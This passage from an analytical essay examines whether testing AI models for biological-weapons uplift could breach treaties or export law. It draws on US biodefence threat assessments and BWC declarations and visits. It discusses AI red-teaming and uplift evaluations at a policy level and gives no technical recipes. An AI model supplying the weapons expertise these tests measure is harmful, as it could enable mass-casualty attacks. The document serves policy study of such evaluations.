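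US export law is less clear than the treaties. It forbids Americans anywhere to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as such a service, but they want the Commerce Department to say so, because researchers might otherwise fear prison for testing what a model can do.

The government may also control the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials were reportedly worried about hacking, not biology. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from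 the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension of these controls to models and remote access unprecedented. A customer challenged the order in court. US officials and judges would decide such questions for an American company, but their rulings would not bind foreign governments in interpreting the treaty.

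A human uplift trial on harmless stand-ins uses living material, so the first part of Article I applies. The Los Alamos study would pass easily, because its harmless bacteria have an obvious peaceful use. There is more doubt about what the participants learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who run real-world uplift studies may inadvertently violate the weapons treaties or national security laws, and that they often rely on harmless tasks as a result.

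Using a stand-in removes the dangerous agent but not all suspicion, because practice with a good stand-in could also train weapons staff. The BWC does not ban laboratory skills, but a state that trained its weapons staff this way would break the treaty by developing the weapon, and the training would be evidence of that. A research ethics board usually approves such a trial in advance, but its job is to protect the volunteers, not to rule on treaty compliance. The home government judges compliance, as do other BWC members if they hear of the trial.

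The hardest case is a laboratory that makes a regulated pathogen or toxin to test whether a model's instructions work. Article I plainly covers the product. The testers could argue that they made very little, destroyed it afterwards and needed the result to set safeguards. A critic would ask why a harmless stand-in would not have been enough. Tucker notes that the treaty does not settle what types and quantities of agent a state may keep for studying threats. The defence would be weakest for a new or enhanced agent, because the test would create the danger it was meant to measure. If the testers also built a device to spread the agent, the dispute over the second part of Article I would apply too.

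National law could apply before a tester has made any virus. The United States requires anyone who possesses a "select agent", one of a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, to register, and failing to do so carries up to five years in prison. Alexanian and colleagues point out that the list includes genetic material that can itself produce some of the infectious viruses, so a tester could commit an offence by holding the right strand of DNA or RNA without registering. The domestic lists they examined in China, India and Japan do not explicitly include synthetic genetic material, so a test that requires registration in the United States might not require it in those countries.

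US health and agriculture officials would handle the registration, and a jury might have to decide whether the purpose was reasonable. For a toxin, the Chemical Weapons Convention would also apply, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could investigate. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a suspicious government could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto any action.

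### Why a lawful test can still look unlawful

Two laboratories could make the same gram of toxin by the same method, and only one might be breaking the law, because their intent could differ. Tucker observes that states find intent so hard to judge that they tend to react to a rival's capabilities instead. The type and quantity of what a laboratory makes are meant to help in judging intent, but they are of little use for most AI tests because a written plan or a model file has no meaningful quantity.

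Governments already disagree about compliance in cases that don't involve AI. The United States faces accusations from Russia and has also accused Russia and North Korea of violating the BWC, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A company's lawyers might be right that its tests are legal, but their opinion would depend on the tests' purpose, which officials in Moscow or Beijing cannot confirm.

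## What happened when biodefence programmes built threats in order to study them?

In the late 1990s, US agencies secretly rebuilt a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria and set up a small factory for imitation anthrax. They wanted to learn what an enemy could do, but the work looked like weapons development. When journalists found out in 2001, the government said it was studying a threat to defend against it, much as an AI laboratory would today. Biodefence specialists call such work threat assessment, and they have argued about it since the Second World War.

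### The 1942 assessment

In 1940 US health and chemical warfare officials thought biological weapons were useful mainly for sabotage. The Army's Surgeon General still wanted countermeasures, so the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to study the subject. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) uses archival records to reconstruct what followed. In February 1942 the committee reported that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible" and even probable. The committee thought it obvious that defenders needed to understand the offence, and that they would have to learn about it through research if nobody had experience of it. A British official wrote that year that offensive studies had no value until they reached "a stage of complete realism".

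Okutani finds a gap in this reasoning. Once the committee had decided that biological warfare was probable, planners stopped estimating how likely it was. They asked only what each microbe could do and whether using it was technically feasible. They knew little about German or Japanese work, so they assumed the enemy had already done whatever American and British scientists found possible. A 1944 intelligence estimate called it "safe to assume" that the Germans were far ahead with anthrax.

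In fact Germany had no such programme. Japan did, but it was dropping plague-infested fleas, not developing anthrax bombs. By the end of the war the United States had spent over $44 million, about $500 million in 2006 dollars, on a programme larger and more sophisticated than either enemy's. The programme had produced no weapons and only one successful new vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest. The researchers on that project, run jointly with Canada, started with the vaccine and considered the virus's potential as a weapon only afterwards.

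In 1949 a new committee again presumed that the United States might be behind, and mostly recommended better medical and civil defences. A year later the military decided to acquire weapons instead, in the hope of deterring an attack. By 1969 it had more than a thousand pounds of dry, lethal agent but few usable medical defences. Officials did not systematically study what the weapons were for until that year, when they found little use for them in war or as a deterrent.

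A foreign analyst could fairly conclude from this history that a programme set up to study defence may turn offensive within a decade. But this programme turned offensive because military leaders chose to build weapons after their own advisers had recommended something else.

### Nixon's renunciation and its exception

President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set out the decision in the then top-secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The memorandum confined biological work to defence, but still allowed "research into those offensive aspects" that officials needed to understand in order to plan defences. Kissinger did not specify which research this covered.

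The BWC left a similar question open, because it does not define the protective purposes it allows. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 1975 memo to the White House, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll asked for more precise guidelines and advised judging types and quantities project by project. Brent Scowcroft, by then national security adviser, issued the guidelines on 23 December 1975. According to Tucker, they allowed work on masks, filters, detectors and decontamination, as well as "vulnerability studies". They did not mention creating new pathogens or ways to turn them into weapons. Tucker reads this omission as a limit, but Scowcroft introduced the examples with "including", so a government lawyer could argue that the list was incomplete.

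Scowcroft also told President Ford, in a memo with the same title as Ingersoll's, that the United States would not fully comply with the treaty until a law stopped private citizens from making biological agents. Scowcroft expected a bill "very shortly". Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* dates the law to 1990, fifteen years after the memo.

For about two decades, the US biodefence programme mostly avoided work that was not clearly defensive. The Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, worked mainly on vaccines and treatments. The programme prohibited its scientists from developing more virulent strains and kept its work unclassified, although it could classify sensitive results. Foreign scientists worked at the institute, and Argentine researchers helped it develop a vaccine against a haemorrhagic fever found in their country.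 David Huxsoll, who commanded the institute in the 1980s, called selective openness "unacceptable" and thought it would be "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies. Okutani doubts that a government such as China's would let Americans test experimental drugs from a classified programme on its citizens.

This openness did not reassure the Soviet Union, which was expanding its own weapons programme. Enemark quotes the memoir of Ken Alibek, who worked in that programme before defecting: "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Alibek and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. In the United States, some critics complained that without threat assessment the biodefence programme lacked focus and was not ready for the new threats that biotechnology made possible.

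### Three secret projects

In the late 1990s, as officials grew more worried about terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret threat assessments. Journalists exposed three of them. Enemark compared each with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, using details that seem to come entirely from those journalists.

| Project | Who ran it | What it involved | Enemark's view of its legality |
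|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | Battelle, a non-profit contractor, for the CIA | Building a Soviet-designed bomblet, filling it with harmless microbes and testing how it spread them | The most likely of the three to be a breach |
| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a plant from commercial equipment, which made two pounds of harmless stand-ins for anthrax | Questionable, because the plant might count as equipment designed for hostile use |
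| Jefferson, 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Reproducing a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified to resist a vaccine | Closest to lawful, because the strain already existed and the plan was to make a gram or less |

Each project addressed a reasonable defensive question. Bacchus tested whether terrorists could assemble such a plant without any government noticing, and Jefferson was meant to find out whether the American vaccine worked against the Russian strain. But even before the tests, officials disagreed about whether Clear Vision was lawful. Some government lawyers thought it was, as long as nobody intended to use the bomblet offensively, while other officials held that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Few people could settle the disagreement. Tucker reports that nobody told Congress about the change in policy, and that even the National Security Council's staff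 did not know about all the classified work.

The New York Times revealed the projects on 4 September 2001. The Bush administration replied that all three complied with the BWC because their intent was defensive. Critics objected most to the bomblet, citing the strict reading of the treaty's ban on delivery devices. Enemark's argument for that reading depends on the word "designed", since a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, even a museum run by a member state could not keep a biological bomblet. James Leonard, who led the US negotiators of the treaty, agreed that they had never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. That makes the strict reading the stronger one, at least as an account of what the American side wanted.

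Leaving all three projects out of US declarations probably did as much damage as the bomblet. BWC members are supposed to exchange information about their biodefence programmes every year, and the United States had long held up its own declarations as a model. Tucker argues that if Iran had secretly done the same work, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty. The administration seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department, but that would excuse only Clear Vision, because agencies within that department ran the other two projects.

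An editorial that month in The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological arms control, argued that routine declarations of the location and general nature of such work would generally have reassured other states. If the same facts leaked instead, they could help officials abroad who wanted provocative programmes of their own. The timing made this worse. In August 2001 the administration had rejected a draft agreement on declarations and inspections, partly because it feared that visits would expose classified threat assessments. Within weeks, other governments could read about the kind of work the administration had wanted to protect.

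### A permanent centre for studying threats

The attacks of 11 September came a week after the Times article, and soon afterwards letters containing anthrax killed five people. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million in 2001, and the government requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Part of the money went to the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up at Fort Detrick. One half of NBACC analyses evidence from biological crimes, and the other does threat characterisation, meaning laboratory studies of what dangerous agents can do.

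In February 2004 NBACC's deputy director, George Korch, presented its plans at a military workshop on pest management. One slide listed the tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark points out that an offensive programme would describe its work in the same words. A year later, a State Department report accused China of keeping some offensive capability and expressed concern about Chinese military research on how bacteria survive in aerosols, although NBACC also planned to study aerosols.

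Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel criticised the plans in a 2004 article, *Biodefense crossing the line*. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) cites the article for the concern that the research might violate the BWC or be interpreted as doing so. Leonard had helped negotiate the treaty, which gave the concern some weight. Gerald Parker, a DHS official, answered some of it in an interview that year. He said NBACC would not make organisms more dangerous for "'what-if' type studies", but might have to test a modified pathogen if validated information suggested that someone else had made one.

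Secrecy made such assurances hard to check. DHS first planned to classify all of NBACC's work but later said it would publish as much as possible. It had the whole building designed so that it could be certified for highly classified work, and it expected more than 95% of about 120 staff to need top-secret clearance. Officials said this would make it easier to move people between projects. According to Okutani, NBACC ran 35 to 50 projects a year, most of them unclassified, and spent most of its budget on traditional agents. Foreign analysts could see the clearances but could not easily confirm these other claims.

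Some of the secrecy was useful. In one case, NBACC identified a threat to the water supply that the responsible department could remedy with a simple change to existing standards, such as a temperature setting. The department could do this without revealing the weakness to anyone who might exploit it.

In 2005 DHS set up a compliance review that partly answers the criticism of the earlier projects. Staff must submit every relevant project for assessment against arms control agreements before it gets funding, and again if it changes significantly. The project leader describes the work and answers 22 questions, including whether it would make an agent more transmissible or use an aerosol chamber. Reviewers independent of the project check the answers and look for anything that might appear suspicious. Harmless projects get a short summary in a briefing book, while the most sensitive ones need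 a presentation and signatures from a group of senior officials.

This review is much stronger than the arrangements that let Clear Vision proceed, though it is hard to say how thorough it was. By July 2007 the senior group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so it cannot have looked closely at most of them. The reviewers also worked for the department whose research they were judging. The White House created an interagency group in 2007, but outsiders knew little about its members or methods. Okutani concludes that the government now knew more about its own research, but that people outside it still knew little.

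NBACC has since become an established part of US biodefence. In *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2020), DHS said it had more than 150 staff and supported intelligence assessments, preparedness and forensic work. Battelle, the contractor behind Clear Vision, won the contract to run NBACC in 2006, and a Battelle institute appointed its current director in 2023, according to the Battelle National Biodefense Institute's *Dr. Nicholas Bergman Selected NBACC Lab Director*. NBACC's forensic work is easier to defend; Infection Control Today (2026) reports that its forensic centre received over 1,000 samples from an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas.

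### The case against building new threats

Tucker's 2004 article was the fullest attack on the policy behind NBACC. It first argued that officials overestimated terrorists' skills. Al-Qaeda's efforts were crude, and no state had ever given terrorists a finished biological weapon. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg later added more evidence for this, finding that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax. He also quotes a 1999 message in which al-Qaeda's second-in-command wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make.

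AI could undermine this part of Tucker's case. Terrorist groups failed largely because they lacked expertise, and uplift tests measure whether a model can supply it. The tests may therefore show whether Tucker's view of terrorists still holds.

Tucker also doubted that defenders could predict what an attacker would build. Defenders tend to assume that an adversary would approach a problem as they would, an error called mirror-imaging. The 1942 assessment is a clear example. Enemark adds that pathogens can be modified in so many ways that planners could go on inventing threats indefinitely, leaving the United States in an arms race with itself. In 2003, for instance, government-funded scientists at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that had made mousepox more dangerous, and found drugs that worked against the altered virus in mice. They later applied the technique to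 cowpox, which can infect people. Enemark cites another critic, Susan Wright, who says that creating such a virus without evidence that anyone poses that threat arguably crosses the line from defence into offence.

Tucker also argued that this research could create the dangers it was supposed to prevent. Rival states might copy it out of fear, and their programmes could become offensive over time. Someone inside a laboratory could also steal a pathogen in a small vial. Leitenberg reports that the number of national biodefence programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. This rise fits Tucker's prediction about copying but does not confirm it, because the anthrax letters had given governments another reason to invest in defence.

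The evidence on insiders is stronger. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's institute, as the person responsible for the letters, although the case never went to trial. In The New York Times, Harris (2008) cited genetic evidence that the powder came from a formulation first made at Fort Detrick. The following year, the institute found 9,202 vials that were not listed in its records. But the institute worked mainly on vaccines and treatments, so these cases show the risk of keeping dangerous pathogens more than the risk of inventing new ones.

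Tucker proposed four remedies:

- The government should declare every biodefence project, including classified ones, while leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. It should explain any decision to say less.
- It should do threat assessments jointly with allies and, if possible, with Russia.
- A board drawn from several agencies should check compliance, and congressional intelligence committees should receive reports even on projects whose existence is secret. Tucker thought an agency's own lawyers might come under pressure to find loopholes.
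- The president should publicly renounce making pathogens more harmful for threat assessment. Testing a strain that another country had already made would need the president's authorisation.

Tucker thought the public renunciation might do the most to build confidence. But a dishonest government could make the same statement, so Tucker also wanted legal protection for scientists who exposed violations, which would make a secret breach harder to hide. The research money could instead go to drugs that work against many agents and to faster vaccine development, neither of which requires creating a new threat.

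### The case for laboratory evidence

Petro and Carus made the best-known defence in *Biological threat characterization research* (2005). They noted that officials have to decide which countermeasures to develop and buy, often using threat assessments that are unclear or late. Advances in biology widen the range of weapons that states could make, while terrorists might choose crude methods that still work. Petro and Carus argued that governments need a way to validate and rank these possible threats, ideally using laboratory data on the hazards. They therefore welcomed the DHS programme, and also called for "strict administrative guidelines and procedures" to keep the research lawful.

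The argument for building a threat in order to study it is strongest when the threat already exists. Russia refused to share its modified anthrax, so the United States could not test its vaccine against that strain without making a copy. Experiments can also show that a feared weapon would not work, which would save money and might calm exaggerated concern.

But laboratory data cannot show who intends to attack. NBACC's first risk assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 agents by combining the estimated likelihood of an attack with its consequences. The likelihoods depended partly on experts' subjective judgements, and Leitenberg argues that the result described America's vulnerabilities more than the threats it faced. The planners of 1942 made a similar mistake, and they could not have learned from experiments on anthrax that Germany had no biological weapons programme.

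Tucker would allow tests on an existing strain, and Petro and Carus wanted strict rules, so the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They differed most over threats that nobody is known to have made. Specialists had still not settled this by 2017, when Watson, Watson and colleagues surveyed US experts in biosecurity and biodefence for *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*. The survey found support for threat characterisation with continued oversight, but also a need for more discussion of "red lines" that the research should not cross. It covered only American specialists, who are not the people such research most needs to reassure.

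### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI evaluation and threat assessment both rely on red-teaming, which means imitating an attacker. Biodefence red-teaming ranged from written scenarios and computer models to making new pathogens, and most AI tests are closer to the scenarios and models. Scientists at Los Alamos set a close precedent when they simulated smallpox attacks on cities and helped officials compare ways of vaccinating the public. "We're trying to be the best terrorists we can be," one of them told The Washington Post in 2005, adding that the simulations would be "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands. Their results were dangerous even though they made no virus and broke no treaty.

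Tucker's distinction between existing and invented threats also applies to AI, though less exactly. A company that tests a model it has already trained resembles the scientists who wanted to copy the Russian anthrax, because the capability exists whether or not anyone measures it. A company that trains the model further on dangerous biology is closer to the scientists who altered cowpox. It can argue that a thief could do the same training, which is more plausible than many guesses about future pathogens because the thief would start from the same model. But the company would still have made something more dangerous than it had before.

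AI companies and biodefence programmes face almost the same problem in showing their intent. DHS asks its project leaders whether their work is for use as a weapon, and a dishonest leader would answer no. Its questions about equipment and agents are more useful because someone else could check the answers. AI companies also review their own tests and have a commercial interest in the outcome, much as the agencies Tucker criticised had budgets to protect.

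AI companies have so far been more open than the agencies behind the three projects, since they publish many of their results. Like NBACC, they keep some tests private to avoid advertising a weakness. If a company secretly ran tests for its government and this later came out, people could trust its published results less too, as happened with the US declarations.

Private ownership can make tests look either more or less defensive. A company has an obvious peaceful reason to test that the CIA did not have, because it wants to sell a product without helping anyone commit mass murder. But Battelle was also a private organisation, and it built a bomblet on a government contract. A foreign government will therefore want to know who pays for the tests and who receives the results. It cannot rely on treaty declarations for this information, because the United States left out even work by its own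 agencies.

Outsiders can test the model in a way they never could test the bomblet, because it is a general product already on sale. Chinese scientists could put harmless versions of the same questions to the commercial model and compare its answers with the published scores, although they could not test the version without safeguards. But Tucker's favourite remedy is harder to use with a general product. The United States could give up inventing pathogens without much harm to its medical research, whereas a company cannot easily remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and keep everything that makes it useful to biologists. The company could more easily promise not to train models specifically for weapons work.

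Most AI tests also produce no physical agent, so they cannot start an epidemic by accident, and they avoid the strongest legal objection to Clear Vision. But the models being tested may be harder to contain than a pathogen. A model file can be copied without anything going missing, and the copy works as well as the original, whereas someone who steals a vial needs the skills to keep the agent alive and grow it.

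## How much confidence have the treaty's declarations and visits produced?

A government that suspects another of hiding a biological weapons programme can read the forms that BWC members are supposed to fill in every year about their own laboratories. It can also ask for a visit, which the other government can refuse. The forms have produced little confidence so far. The Soviet Union submitted them for several years while running the largest biological weapons programme ever known. Visits have been more informative, but they have rarely reached the places that caused the most suspicion. AI laboratories have similar options, since they can describe their testing or let someone look at it.

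### What governments have to declare

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce what they called "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Diplomats call these exchanges confidence-building measures (CBMs). Experts drew up the first forms in 1987, covering four subjects, and a review conference in 1991 doubled the number of subjects. Members last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped one on contacts between scientists and made small revisions elsewhere. Shearer, Potter and colleagues observe in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that the forms have barely changed since the early versions, despite radical changes in biology.

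Governments should send in their answers for each calendar year by 15 April of the following year. *How to submit*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists six current forms.

| Form | Subject |
|---|---|
| A | Part 1: research centres and laboratories. Part 2: biodefence programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events caused by toxins |
| C | Publication of research results |
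| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
| G | Factories that make vaccines |

Part 2 of Form A matters most to anyone who suspects that a biodefence programme is a cover for weapons work. A government first states whether it has a biodefence programme, either on its own territory or under its control elsewhere.

If the answer is yes, the government describes the aims, budget and funding sources of each programme and summarises the main activities, which range from vaccines, detectors and protective equipment to studies of virulence and of how microbes behave in the air. It also has to state whether companies, universities or other outside bodies do any of the work, what share of the money they receive and what they do with it. It attaches a chart showing who reports to whom.

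Each facility that devotes a substantial part of its resources to the programme then needs its own entry, with:

- its location, and the floor area of its laboratories at each level of containment;
- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian and by profession, and roughly how many contractors work there;
- who pays for the work, and how much goes to research, development and testing;
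- the types of microbe and toxin that staff study, and any outdoor tests with aerosols;
- its policy on publishing results, with a list of the past year's papers.

From answers like these, an outsider could spot a laboratory with hundreds of scientists, a large budget and almost no publications. But a small project inside a large programme might not show up, because governments do not have to describe individual experiments or give the reasons for them. Each government also decides what counts as a "substantial" part of a facility's resources. The US declarations omitted the secret projects that journalists exposed in 2001, and other members could not have discovered the omission from the forms alone.

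### Who fills in the forms, and who reads them?

In every year before 2021, at least half of the members submitted no declaration. Participation has grown since then, with Shearer and colleagues counting 104 submissions in 2023. The head of the treaty's small support office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, gives a record figure of 113 for 2024 in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva. The unit reported in its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) that 108 of the 189 members had submitted by 12 September 2025, so that year was likely to set another record.

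Much of the growth seems to come from practical help. Since 2022 the support unit has held 55 training events for 1,888 people, and the number of members that have never submitted a form fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. This suggests that many governments had been silent because they lacked staff or know-how, not because they had something to hide. Bhutan's delegation argued in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than political will. A missing form is therefore weak evidence against a small country, though it would be harder to excuse in a country with a large biodefence programme. The support unit pays for most of this help with voluntary donations, and it has warned that the progress could reverse if they stopped.

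Most of the forms are restricted, which means other governments can read them but the public, including academics and campaign groups, cannot. Only 31 of the 104 submissions in 2023 were public, and members restricted 65% of the submissions that had arrived by August 2025. Belgium and the United States each submitted both a public and a restricted version in 2023.

No international body analyses what the forms contain. The support unit, which members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four, has a mandate only to collect them, pass them on and count them. Translation is another obstacle, because governments can write in any of six languages. One person interviewed by Shearer and colleagues recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. A new website has offered machine translation since 2024,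 but only for public forms, because the software belongs to an outside company.

Governments can read each other's forms, but few seem to do so often. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who act as national contact points for the treaty. It found that 29% never looked at other countries' forms, 30% hardly ever did, and 34% sometimes did. Only 7%, or about four people, read them regularly. Intelligence agencies may well read a rival's forms more closely, and would have no reason to mention it in a survey, but most governments' forms still appear to have almost no readers.

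### What diplomats and experts think of the forms

Shearer and colleagues, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, studied how members could get more value from the forms without much extra work. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. The people interviewed included 38 who worked on or with national delegations and 15 independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. They sorted the transcripts and notes under 73 headings and concentrated on themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that one group raised much more often than the other.

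The sample leans towards people who already take the forms seriously. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that submit regularly, and about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The participant list includes nobody from Russia, China or Iran. The study is therefore better evidence of how the forms work among governments on fairly good terms than of how a suspicious rival sees them.

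Many interviewees thought the forms did some good, but some of the clearest benefits went to the governments that filled them in. Officials had to find out which ministries and laboratories did relevant work, and sometimes discovered gaps in their own laws. This kind of review might help an AI company too, but it does not reassure anyone abroad.

The interviewees disagreed about whether governments have to take part. The 1986 conference described the measures as "politically binding", which some delegations read as an obligation and others as encouragement. Many interviewees also worried about the quality of the answers. They suspected certain governments of deliberately leaving things out, but also blamed honest mistakes, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence. Nobody is responsible for asking a government to explain a doubtful answer, so readers often cannot tell whether an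 error was deliberate.

Some of the questions are also out of date. The forms focus mostly on laboratories with the highest level of containment, but scientists can do much dangerous work at lower levels. Modern methods need less space and fewer people, so floor area and staff numbers reveal less than they did in 1991. News of outbreaks and lists of scientific papers now appear online long before a government declares them.

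Russia has proposed adding a form on military biological work that a country does abroad. Several interviewees thought the motive was political and feared that the form would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific cooperation with poorer countries. One liked the idea in principle but could not take it seriously because of who had proposed it and why. A reasonable question can lose its value if other governments think the country proposing it wants material for propaganda.

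Shearer and colleagues recommend several changes, many of which would not need the agreement of every member:

- Governments with experience should help others with their first submission, which takes the most work. Newcomers could start with a single form and add more each year.
- More governments should publish their forms, or at least the parts that are not sensitive.
- Someone should analyse the forms centrally, whether the support unit, a group of members or outside researchers.
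- Members should have a friendly way to ask each other about the answers, less formal than a complaint under the treaty.
- A new working group could revise the forms between 2028 and 2031.

The follow-up questions would probably increase confidence the most. A reader who can ask why a laboratory has doubled its staff for aerosol work, and can check part of the answer, learns more than from a dozen new declarations about vaccine factories. But some interviewees feared that governments would take such questions as an accusation and stop submitting declarations, and the countries with the most to hide would presumably stop first.

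The head of the support unit told members in 2025 that the forms "were not designed to be tools for assessing compliance". That limit may be reasonable, but a government that fears a secret weapons programme mainly wants to know whether the other side is complying.

### What the Soviet Union declared

At the same meeting, the Russian delegation said that its country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987. Few members can say the same, but Moscow's early submissions show that regular participation proves little.

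The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. It was also expanding its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian biotechnology organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they were still telling foreign scientists this in the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union submitted its first declaration forms. Those forms did not mention any offensive work. The original set had no question about weapons programmes, so officials could deceive other members largely by omission.

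A defector exposed the programme, which the forms had not revealed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described what Biopreparat really did. Britain and the United States protested in private, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let specialists from both countries into four Biopreparat institutes. The hosts were evasive and restricted what the visitors could see. The visitors still left more worried than they had arrived, because what they saw included chambers for testing aerosols and far more production capacity than vaccine research needed.

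In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat official who had not believed Nixon's renunciation, made a return visit to American sites. Alibek later wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme, although officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that they did. Earlier visits to Soviet sites had raised suspicion of a programme that was in fact offensive, and the return visit correctly lowered the suspicion of one well-informed visitor.

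The Soviet Union broke up that month. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme and banned further offensive work. Treaty members had added Form F, for declaring past programmes, only the year before, and Russia used it to declare offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. The Soviet Union, and then briefly Russia, had therefore been breaking the treaty for all seventeen years since it came into force. The new form gave Russia a place to record the admission, but Pasechnik's evidence and the change of government did much more to prompt it. The declaration gave little detail, and American and British officials did not accept it as complete.

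### The visits between Russia, Britain and the United States

The three governments tried to settle their remaining doubts with more visits. In a joint statement of September 1992, Russia agreed to let American and British teams into any non-military biological site at any time. The teams could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they protected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow, and Russia would get similar access in return.

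The visits to non-military sites went ahead in 1993 and 1994. Western specialists visited several Russian plants and institutes, and Russian specialists visited sites in the United States and Britain. One was a Pfizer factory in Indiana, on a site where the US Army had prepared to make biological weapons during the Second World War. Russian visitors could therefore find a link to past weapons work in America too, regardless of what Pfizer was making there.

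The visits to military sites never took place. The governments could not agree on rules for them, and the process had died out by the mid-1990s. The Russian defence ministry's laboratories, which worried Western officials most, stayed closed to visitors.

Giving each side the same access made the agreement fair and probably helped Russia to accept it. But it also meant that the Americans and British had to offer access in return for every Russian site they wanted to see. Part of this burden fell on drug companies, which had nothing to do with the dispute and had trade secrets to protect. Both sides had most to lose from letting visitors into the remaining sites, and the promise of access to those sites proved to have very little value.

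### The inspection system that members never adopted

Meanwhile, the treaty's members were trying to set up regular inspections that would apply to them all. From 1995 a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The draft would have made declarations compulsory and provided for visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected breaches and an organisation to run the system.

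The Bush administration rejected this draft in August 2001, citing the risk to secrets and arguing that the protocol would do little to catch a determined cheat. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American objection stopped it. Several delegations had wanted to carry on, according to CBW Events (2025), whose daily reports cover the treaty's meetings.

Both American arguments had some merit. A weapons programme can fit into a small laboratory, and inspectors who find clean equipment may not be able to tell what it held a month earlier. But inspections also affect governments that are not cheating. CBW Events points out that routine visits encourage states to keep their declarations accurate and up to date, because visitors may check them against the facility. The BWC has no protocol, so nobody checks its members' declarations in this way.

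### Visits by invitation

Some governments have since invited visitors voluntarily. France proposed these peer reviews in 2011 and hosted the first trial in Paris in December 2013. Experts from other member states looked at how the French authorities carry out the treaty, including their rules on dangerous microbes. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015. The reviews dealt mainly with laws and procedures. They were a good way to exchange advice and could show that officials took the treaty seriously, but a government with a well-hidden weapons programme might have done just as well in a review.

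Germany went further in 2016 by inviting foreign experts into its armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich. They could see the laboratories and speak to the staff, and they found nothing that conflicted with a defensive purpose. In November 2018 Georgia let 22 experts from 17 countries visit a laboratory in Tbilisi that the United States had paid for and that Russia had accused of weapons work. Russia did not take part in the visit, and the experts reported that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes.

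The visits to Munich and Tbilisi are better evidence than a declaration form, because the hosts could not control everything that an experienced microbiologist might notice. But the hosts chose the site and date and could prepare, and most of the visitors were not the people who most needed convincing. A visit of a day or two shows what a laboratory is doing at the time, but little about what it did the year before and nothing about other laboratories.

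Members are divided over whether the treaty should encourage more of these visits. Switzerland argued in August 2025 that voluntary exercises had proved their value. As CBW Events explains in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), some members see them as a distraction from formal verification, and others as a way to test ideas for it. Both views could be right, because a government can use peer reviews to put off inspections, but negotiators would find it hard to design inspections that nobody had tried.

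### What built confidence, and what only produced paper?

The Soviet forms and the 1991 visits concerned the same programme. Soviet officials could easily leave the weapons work out of a form, but they had to work much harder to hide it from visitors, and failed. Accepting the visits was therefore a more credible signal than sending in the forms.

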